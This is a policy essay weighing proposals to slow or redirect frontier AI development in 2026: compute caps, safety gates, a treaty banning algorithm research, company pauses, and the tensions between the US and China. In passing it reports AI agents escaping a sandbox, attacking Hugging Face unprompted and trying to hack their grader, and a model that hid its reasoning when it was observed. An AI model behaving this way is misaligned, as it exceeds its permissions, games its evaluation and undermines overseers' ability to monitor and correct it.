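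Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would verify the figures. A job would count as capability work if it improved capability at all, even if it also improved safety. RLHF would count, so a safety team working on it would have to compete with other researchers for the capped share of compute.

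They admit that they can't define capability work precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use exempt computing power for work with large capability side effects. But those effects are hard to measure. For example, an auditor who inspected the chips used for research on induction heads would have seen people studying existing models, with no sign that somebody would use the results to design a new one.

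Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid classifying every job. Companies would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. A company would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors could read the results. But competitors would also get any real safety result that has a capability side effect.

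#### How a cap could fail

A cap set as a share of total computing power allows more computing as the company buys more chips. If the total doubles every year, 15% of it after two years equals 60% of the original total, which is nearly the 64% the company used before the cap. The cap still slows the company, which would otherwise be using far more by then. To avoid this problem, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed limit in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, such as a tenth of what companies spend at the end of 2026, or zero.

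A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve, because researchers can do more with the same number of chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure the capabilities of the best models and adjust the limits if progress is still too fast.

The end of a cap could also be dangerous. A company that went from 15% back to 64% overnight would more than quadruple its research computing power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. A government could make the end less sudden by raising the cap in small steps.

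Some alternatives would restrict less. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on research computing power, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a limit on single training runs in case companies evade the other two. The hard limits are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow more gradually. The think tank IFP proposes waiting until automated AI research crosses a defined danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to move resources to customers, new applications or safer research.

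A domestic cap doesn't bind companies abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on US companies would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, since slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy.

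### Safety gates

A safety gate blocks a company from training or deploying a model until the company shows that the model is safe enough. The company typically has to write a safety case arguing that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it addresses their concerns.

Amodei's fifth element is a gate that the government would enforce, and OpenAI proposed another gate on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes an essay in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for a series of capability thresholds. To pass each one, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

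OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

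Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several weaknesses in OpenAI's plan. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The essay also doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei would rely on the law.

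A safety check before release can fail when the developer itself decides whether to release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra, its flagship model of 2026. According to Rodriguez, testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

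#### The case for caps over gates

Westover mainly objects that a gate acts too late and covers too little. Even if a perfect test could identify every dangerous deployment, a company approaching the threshold would still have dangerous algorithms and half-finished models that a foreign government could steal. He compares the plan to driving at full speed towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other companies and countries than slowing down now, and it may leave too little time to negotiate.

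Westover's other main objection is that no perfect test exists. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model that could do great harm is safe, so auditors would have to make debatable judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. He also worries that vague standards would allow favouritism, and that gates might hold companies back for too long while an adversary builds powerful AI.

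The pressure can get a dangerous model approved even when the auditor is honest. An auditor might have a 20% chance of wrongly approving the model at each review, and the company can revise its argument and try again. If the reviews are independent, the model then has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts.

Westover would restrict the inputs to AI research until the science of risk assessment improves. He suggests a six-month wait before companies use new models for this research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for it, a cap on research computing power, or some combination. He thinks incidents in 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, are already enough evidence that development at full speed is unsafe.

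#### The case for gates

A gate can distinguish between safe and dangerous work, which a compute cap can't. Under a cap, a company gets no extra computing power for choosing a safer design. Lifland and colleagues therefore describe a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, as their best guess at the ideal regime. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. Companies could also advance when there was a strong case that doing so was safe, and use the resulting models for safety research.

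The details of such a limit matter. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to keep the risk of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. If the total risk were 1% each month, the cumulative risk would reach 11% after a year and 45% after five. A regulator would also have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%, which nobody can currently do.

The group's position is consistent, because Lifland and colleagues also say that gates need more preparation and are harder to run well than limits on computing power. The choice depends mainly on how good the assessors are. While they can't reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a gate has little advantage over a cap and is easier to dispute. A cap requires them to judge whether a job is capability research instead of whether a model is safe. That is still difficult, but mistakes usually do less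 harm.

### A ban on algorithm research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose the strictest limits. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Both limits are low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

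The treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on training alone would soon stop working. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, then in just over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what now takes 10^24.

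The same trend affects small groups of chips. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. An H100 working efficiently performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After two years of threefold improvement each year, they could reach the same capability in less than three months. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

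Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery, or a new approach to AI that needs few chips, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

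These checks would catch people who use a new idea in a monitored run more easily than people who only develop it. A country could also run a secret project or refuse to join the treaty. The coalition would respond with export controls and sanctions, and might eventually take stronger action to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can predict how well this would work, and that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

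Automated research makes the ban harder to enforce, because a government can't interview every copy of an AI that does research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before developers have trained AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, the treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive. METR's finding that AI already contributes much of Anthropic's faster progress suggests that time may be running out for a treaty that only controls training.

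The ban would probably also restrict some safety research. Scher and colleagues want it to be as narrow as possible and would make exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. But a better method of alignment training may also improve training in general, and somebody would have to decide whether researchers could work on it.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first clearly documented pause of the year followed an attack in July, in which several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI then suspended the training of one of the models involved while it strengthened the test environment.

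In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company used the time to make its research environments more secure and to monitor more of its models' activity. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

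The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. NDTV Profit's account of the November essay gives no restart date. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack.

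Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, a finished model, from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Holding back a release costs a company revenue, but the company can still use the model in its own research.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is still in force in early December. The company moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It had told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Anthropic continued other work and released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

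Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. OpenAI similarly says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would help with both problems. They would show, for example, whether the chips that Anthropic didn't use for pretraining in November went to customers, to safety work or to other capability research.

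## The case for slowing development and the case against

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026 for the sake of safety, but slower development doesn't make AI safer by itself. The argument for a general slowdown has four premises:

1. Safety research is behind capability research.
2. People would use the added time to make AI safer.
3. The delay wouldn't do more harm than it prevents.
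4. Enough companies and countries would comply.

Suppose a slowdown postpones dangerous AI by D years. Each year of extra safety work lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by r percentage points, and each year of waiting exposes people to h points of risk from everything else. J is any one-off increase in risk, for example because a less careful company takes the lead. Leaving aside the benefits that people have to wait for, the slowdown lowers the total risk if

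D · (r − h) > J

Nobody has measured these quantities, but the premises depend on each other. Someone who thinks each extra year would help safety research a lot can accept a larger risk from losing the lead. If a company slows down alone, D is small and J may be large, so its slowdown can do harm even if it would be worthwhile for everyone to slow down together.

### Pacing, pausing and halting

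People who agree that AI is moving too fast often want different things. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive, either in the US or worldwide. Under Amodei's milder version, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

A conditional pause stops some work when a particular event occurs. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together only when a model fails a set of tests. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were also responses to particular events, but they applied only to OpenAI.

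The treaty that Scher and colleagues want would impose a full halt, potentially for decades, whether or not any model had failed a test. It is much harder to show that so long a halt is needed than to show that pacing is, and a halt would also postpone far more of AI's benefits. Someone who doubts that today's models are dangerous can still support a conditional pause, because it takes effect only if a model fails a test.

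### Whether safety is behind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

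Amodei's other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Without being asked, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to break into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

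The attack is good evidence that a leading company couldn't reliably control the models it already had. Amodei's forecast is weaker evidence, because it combines a guess about capability with the assumption that alignment won't improve much in the meantime. That assumption may be right. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, in support of mandatory audits. She said that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

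President Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Amodei does have an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and rules that slow everyone tend to protect whoever is ahead. But OpenAI itself confirmed the attack, so doubts about Amodei's motives are a better reason to examine his remedy than to deny the problem.

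AI can speed up safety research too, so faster capability research doesn't by itself mean safety is falling further behind. But safety research probably gains less from automation than capability research does, and nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than people.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when calls for one first became widespread, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. If a slowdown delayed critical levels of capability by even one or two years, and researchers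 spent that time on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he thinks companies would use a slowdown to improve, which is their operations, the alignment of their models, their understanding of what happens inside those models, and their testing. Companies could start on all of these without a new discovery, which makes it more believable that they would use the time well. A slowdown could also free people to do this work. If safety research is 7% of the field and a tenth of everyone else moved into it, safety research would more than double, though the newcomers would need time to learn the subject.

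#### One or two years, or many

Whether two years is enough depends on how quickly research lowers the risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, two extra years would lower the risk from 50% to 48%, and bringing it near zero would take about 50 years.

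Amodei must expect much faster progress. He said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going very badly. To get from 25% to 5% in two years, researchers would have to lower the risk by ten points a year, ten times McAleese's rate. That is conceivable, since there are now more researchers, and they have better models to study and AI systems to help them. But McAleese called his own estimate very uncertain, and Amodei's optimism is also a matter of judgement.

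Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. They doubt that a year or two is enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems doing much of the research. Amodei could agree and still be right that two years would help greatly, because lowering a risk a lot is easier than nearly removing it. But in November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

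The US may not be able to gain even Amodei's one or two years on its own. ChinaTalk estimates that the US leads China by little more than a year at best, so a two-year slowdown would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

#### Whether people should have started earlier

Some people dispute that time was worth so little in 2023. In March that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Yudkowsky had wanted slower progress ten years before that. He and Soares cared most about serial, theoretical work, which doesn't need good models, so for them a year lost in 2023 is as serious as a year lost now.

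Amodei's argument is stronger for experimental research than for policy work. A six-month pause in 2023 would have postponed the models of 2026 by up to six months without giving researchers any longer to study them. But he also wants more time for public debate about AI, and governments could have started drafting laws and training inspectors without waiting for a dangerous model. A government that had used an earlier pause for this would be better able to limit AI development now, though governments might not have done so before the incidents of 2026.

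### Why safety research needs the ability to stop

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that much safety research is useful only to people who can hold capability back. It uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor's safety range is the highest capability level it can develop or use safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The actor is safe as long as its frontier stays below its safety range. Safety research raises the range, capability research raises the frontier, and risk evaluation tracks both.

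Suppose a company's safety range is at level 6 and rises by one level a year, while its frontier is at level 5 and rises by two. After a year both are at level 7. With good evaluations, the company will know that its next model would be unsafe. If it can slow to one level a year, it will stay within its safety range, but if competition forces it to continue at two, it will be a full level beyond that range a year later. Equally accurate evaluations therefore prevent the danger only if the company can slow down.

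This applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, audits of a model's goals and forecasts of AI progress. It also applies to safeguards that work only up to some level of capability, such as many methods for controlling a model that may be misaligned. Much safety research falls into these categories. OpenAI released Astra after testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe, which shows how little a test may achieve when the developer is free to carry on.

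The argument supports building the means for a conditional pause early, but it doesn't prove that companies should slow down today. In the example, the company is safe for the whole first year and needs to be able to slow down only at the end of it. Evaluations also have some value even if no company slows down, because they can show which safeguards a model needs or persuade a government to act. But a researcher who justifies a capability side effect by the warnings the research will provide should ask whether anyone could act on those warnings.

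Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss the objection that slowing capability would slow any safety research that needs advanced models. They reply that technical work alone can't prevent many of the dangers. An aligned AGI could still fall into the hands of someone who wants to dominate the world. Countries could go to war to stop a rival from building one, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, agreements and new institutions, which better models can't speed up much. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

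### The harm a slowdown could do

#### Benefits that arrive later

Amodei takes seriously the benefits that slower development would delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI could prevent half of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then mean 30 million preventable deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. If we count only people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. McAleese guesses that a year's delay would lower it by one point, which is above this threshold, though not by a huge margin. The case for delay is far stronger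 if we also count future generations, because a delay would do them little harm, while extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

The loss from slowing development also depends on what slows down. Companies that introduce new models more slowly can still offer their existing ones, and doctors and scientists are probably far from getting everything they can out of those. Existing models would not make up for a halt lasting decades, which would postpone cures that need much more capable systems.

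#### Dangers that continue meanwhile

An AI that people could trust might protect them from other catastrophes, so delaying it also carries risk. McAleese analyses this using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from being in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up with time. Delay increases the total state risk but gives people longer to prepare for the transition.

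McAleese takes his figures for other risks from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. They are the chances of an existential catastrophe over a century:

| Source of risk | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
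| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | about 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | about 1 in 50 |

The first five are state risks and together total about 0.003% a year. If a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, it removes about 300 times as much risk as these five add in that time.

The last three are mostly step risks from other new technologies. They total about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and are the best argument for hurrying. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people through the other transitions. Bostrom once ranked superintelligence ahead of nanotechnology for this reason. But changing the order helps only if AI goes well, and hurrying makes that less likely. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, still under a tenth of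 the assumed gain from a year of alignment research. McAleese would rather slow all the dangerous technologies together. If that is impossible, he thinks delaying AI by a year might still help, but delaying it by centuries would be unwise.

These figures predate models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Existing models would stay in use during a slowdown, so the danger from their misuse would continue. The yearly risk of waiting is therefore probably higher than it was in 2022. That risk would have to be more than ten times Ord's figure to cancel a one-point gain, but a much smaller increase would matter to someone who thinks alignment research is achieving little.

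#### Losing the lead to a less careful company

A company that slows down alone may lose influence as well as customers. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and competitors copy those practices to keep up. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have told them.

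Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. The strategy therefore has its own capability side effect, probably much larger than any safety paper's. He believes Anthropic's record justifies it. This is hard to check because, although outsiders can see some of the practices that spread, they can't see how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. A slowdown that binds every company avoids this tradeoff, because no company has to give up influence to slow down.

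#### Losing the lead to China

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for an international race before they attack it. AGI is feasible soon. Whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. National security depends on who that is, and other countries are racing or soon will be. The table gives the payoffs for two countries on this view, with A's payoff first:

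| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes every kind of AI catastrophe more likely. They count nuclear war among these catastrophes. For example, AI might help one country find another's missile submarines and so strike without fear of retaliation. A race leaves less time to defuse such a crisis. But this change alone doesn't remove the dilemma, since 1 is still better than 0.

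The more important objection concerns the 4 for racing alone. A small lead may not bring dominance. A country might need AI far beyond its rival's, and the rival can prevent this by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or even bombing them. Racing alone also brings the danger of losing control of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that these problems lower the payoff to 2.5. A country then does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

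3q > 2.5q + 1 · (1 − q)

which means that q has to be more than two thirds. The size of that threshold comes from invented numbers, but the conclusion doesn't. If winning a race is worth less than mutual restraint, what a country should do depends on what it expects of the other, and treaties and inspections can change that expectation.

None of this helps much if a rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do in that case. They think it is implausible that a rival would be certain to race, and that a country makes this more likely by racing itself.

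#### A jump when the slowdown ends

A pause, like a compute cap, could end in a burst of progress if companies kept buying chips in the meantime. In the worst case, AI might make three years' progress in the year after a two-year pause, and so end up where it would have been without the pause. Safety researchers would have spent two years with the old models and had only a third of the usual time with each new one.

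Whether this is worse than no pause depends on what the researchers need. Theorists who work without advanced models would be no better or worse off, because the deadline hasn't moved. Researchers who learn mainly from the newest models, as Amodei thinks most now do, would be worse off. This is a good objection to a short pause with a fixed end, but a weaker one to pacing or to a limit that governments relax in stages.

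McAleese worries that cheap, plentiful hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford a safety team, and make it harder for them all to agree. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a four-year delay would let a company train the same system on a quarter of the budget. Leading companies could prevent this by using the best hardware as soon as it appears, but that would speed up AI development. He thinks slowing hardware progress might be better, though chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

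### Who would comply

#### The companies and their employees

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want companies and countries to have the tools to do so together, because each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

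The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

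So many senior people signed that it is hard to claim only outsiders are worried. Their signatures are weaker evidence that companies would comply, since a company gives up nothing by asking for tools. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, also agreed with Amodei's call in September, but the companies still face the same commercial pressure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares two precedents. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference did much to keep research on the new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI companies resemble Boeing more than the biologists, so a voluntary slowdown would probably need inspectors or a law behind it.

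#### The US government

Trump has rejected a slowdown. He said in September that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that when technology leaders asked for guardrails, he answered that all the country needs is a smart president. Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits.

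His administration has nevertheless held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. The government did this with few rules and little transparency. It can evidently hold back a finished model when it sees a threat to national security, but that is very different from limiting how fast companies develop the next one.

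The new Democratic Congress may push harder for limits on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds some support in both parties for measures as strong as mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. One incoming member of the House has called for a pause on AI development. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. It also suggests that the states may act faster than Congress.

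#### The Chinese government

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for both cooperating with China and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US wanted technological hegemony.

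*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes Chinese researchers' objections in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

As Xiang points out, a larger lead gives US companies more room to slow down safely, but a country that is losing access to chips has little reason to accept a second limit from the same rival. The US could instead offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep them in place.

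The Chinese critics were mainly attacking containment, so their reaction is weak evidence about how China would respond to an offer of equal limits. China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI, and Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework. After Trump and Xi met in late September, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't require either side to slow development.

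### Whether to pause before negotiating

In his November essay, Amodei favours steering and slowing AI development but opposes a pause, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

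The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and signal to China that the US is serious. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. The aim is to prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

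A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because it requires the US to give up progress. But it also limits the time for talks. If the US leads by 6 or 7 months and China keeps going, three months of talks could use up nearly half the lead, which would give China's negotiators a reason to delay. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese companies would have less to copy during the pause. Amodei's approach protects the lead, but it gives China less evidence that the US would ever accept a limit on itself.

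If the talks failed, the two plans would look much alike, with US companies developing AI about as slowly as their lead allowed, so the main question is how much a pause would improve the chance of a deal. Suppose a deal would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and the lead lost during a failed pause would raise it by 2. The pause is then worth trying if it makes a deal at least 10 percentage points more likely. Amodei might expect a smaller improvement, or a much worse result from losing the lead. Lifland and his colleagues also value a deal more than Amodei does, because they don't believe the US can gain enough time without one.

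## The case for redirecting development

A slowdown changes when powerful AI arrives. People could also try to change which AI capabilities arrive first, and what AI systems work on once they can do research. This would apply Bostrom's principle about the order of inventions to developments within AI. It helps only if people can advance the helpful capabilities without bringing the dangerous ones forward by as much.

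### Helpful and dangerous capabilities

Proposals for an international AI project usually give it control of all frontier training. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. It proposes that governments limit the dangerous capabilities, permit generally useful ones such as cancer screening, and encourage those that help people deal with the risks of AI.

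The plan is mainly a response to the risk of AI that can do AI research. Once AI can do all of it, progress could become extremely fast, and AI could soon go from systems that people can easily control to a superintelligence that they can't. The international project would therefore have a monopoly on training runs above a high computing threshold that aim at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Companies could still train equally large models for other purposes. Under a strict version of the plan, they would need permission and have to accept oversight. Under a looser version, they wouldn't need permission, but they would break the law if their model meaningfully improved the automation of AI research.

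The capabilities that Forethought wants to speed up mostly help people make decisions:

| Capability | What it would help people do |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | See which AI capabilities are coming |
| Policy analysis | Find possible responses and compare their effects |
| Ethical deliberation | Think through new questions, such as how to treat digital minds |
| Making agreements | Find treaties or trades that benefit both sides |
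| Rapid education | Keep up with fast technological and political change |

Forethought would like AI to become superhuman in these narrow fields, as it did in chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous systems exist. Governments could pay for this through grants and prizes, build the systems themselves, or promise to buy access to any AI that reaches a given standard.

Companies and countries would give up less under this plan than under a halt. Companies could still do profitable frontier research, and countries outside the project would share many of the benefits, so they would have less reason to race. Some of these tools are worth giving even to a rival. For example, if both the US and China had an AI that was good at finding acceptable treaties, each would gain from the other having it.

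The plan's weak point is its restriction on AI that can meaningfully do AI research. A reader of the note asked how anyone would define such AI, and third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. Forethought compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works without a precise list of what counts as fraud. But fraud is easier to separate from ordinary business than AI research is from ordinary programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding tool alone accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. A strict ban would probably now cover some of the industry's most popular products, so companies would have more reason to resist or evade it than Forethought expected. The other half of the plan avoids this problem because a government can pay for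 better forecasting tools without forbidding anything.

### When safety costs most

The value of a helpful capability depends on when it arrives, because the extra investment needed to keep AI safe (the "safety tax") probably changes as AI improves.

The tax may be fairly low for an early AGI about as capable as a person. Such a system would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity, and a company looking for signs of subversion would have a good chance of noticing them. The tax may also be low for a strong superintelligence, which would arrive after a great deal of alignment research, much of it done by AI. Researchers might by then know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision. The tax would therefore be highest for moderately superhuman AI, which could already do enormous damage when the theory needed to make it safe might not exist yet.

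Uneven automation could make this middle period worse, because AI might have automated capability research but not safety research. Before that, while people do most of the research, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Afterward, AI may be able to speed up every field, so that progress depends on where people choose to use it.

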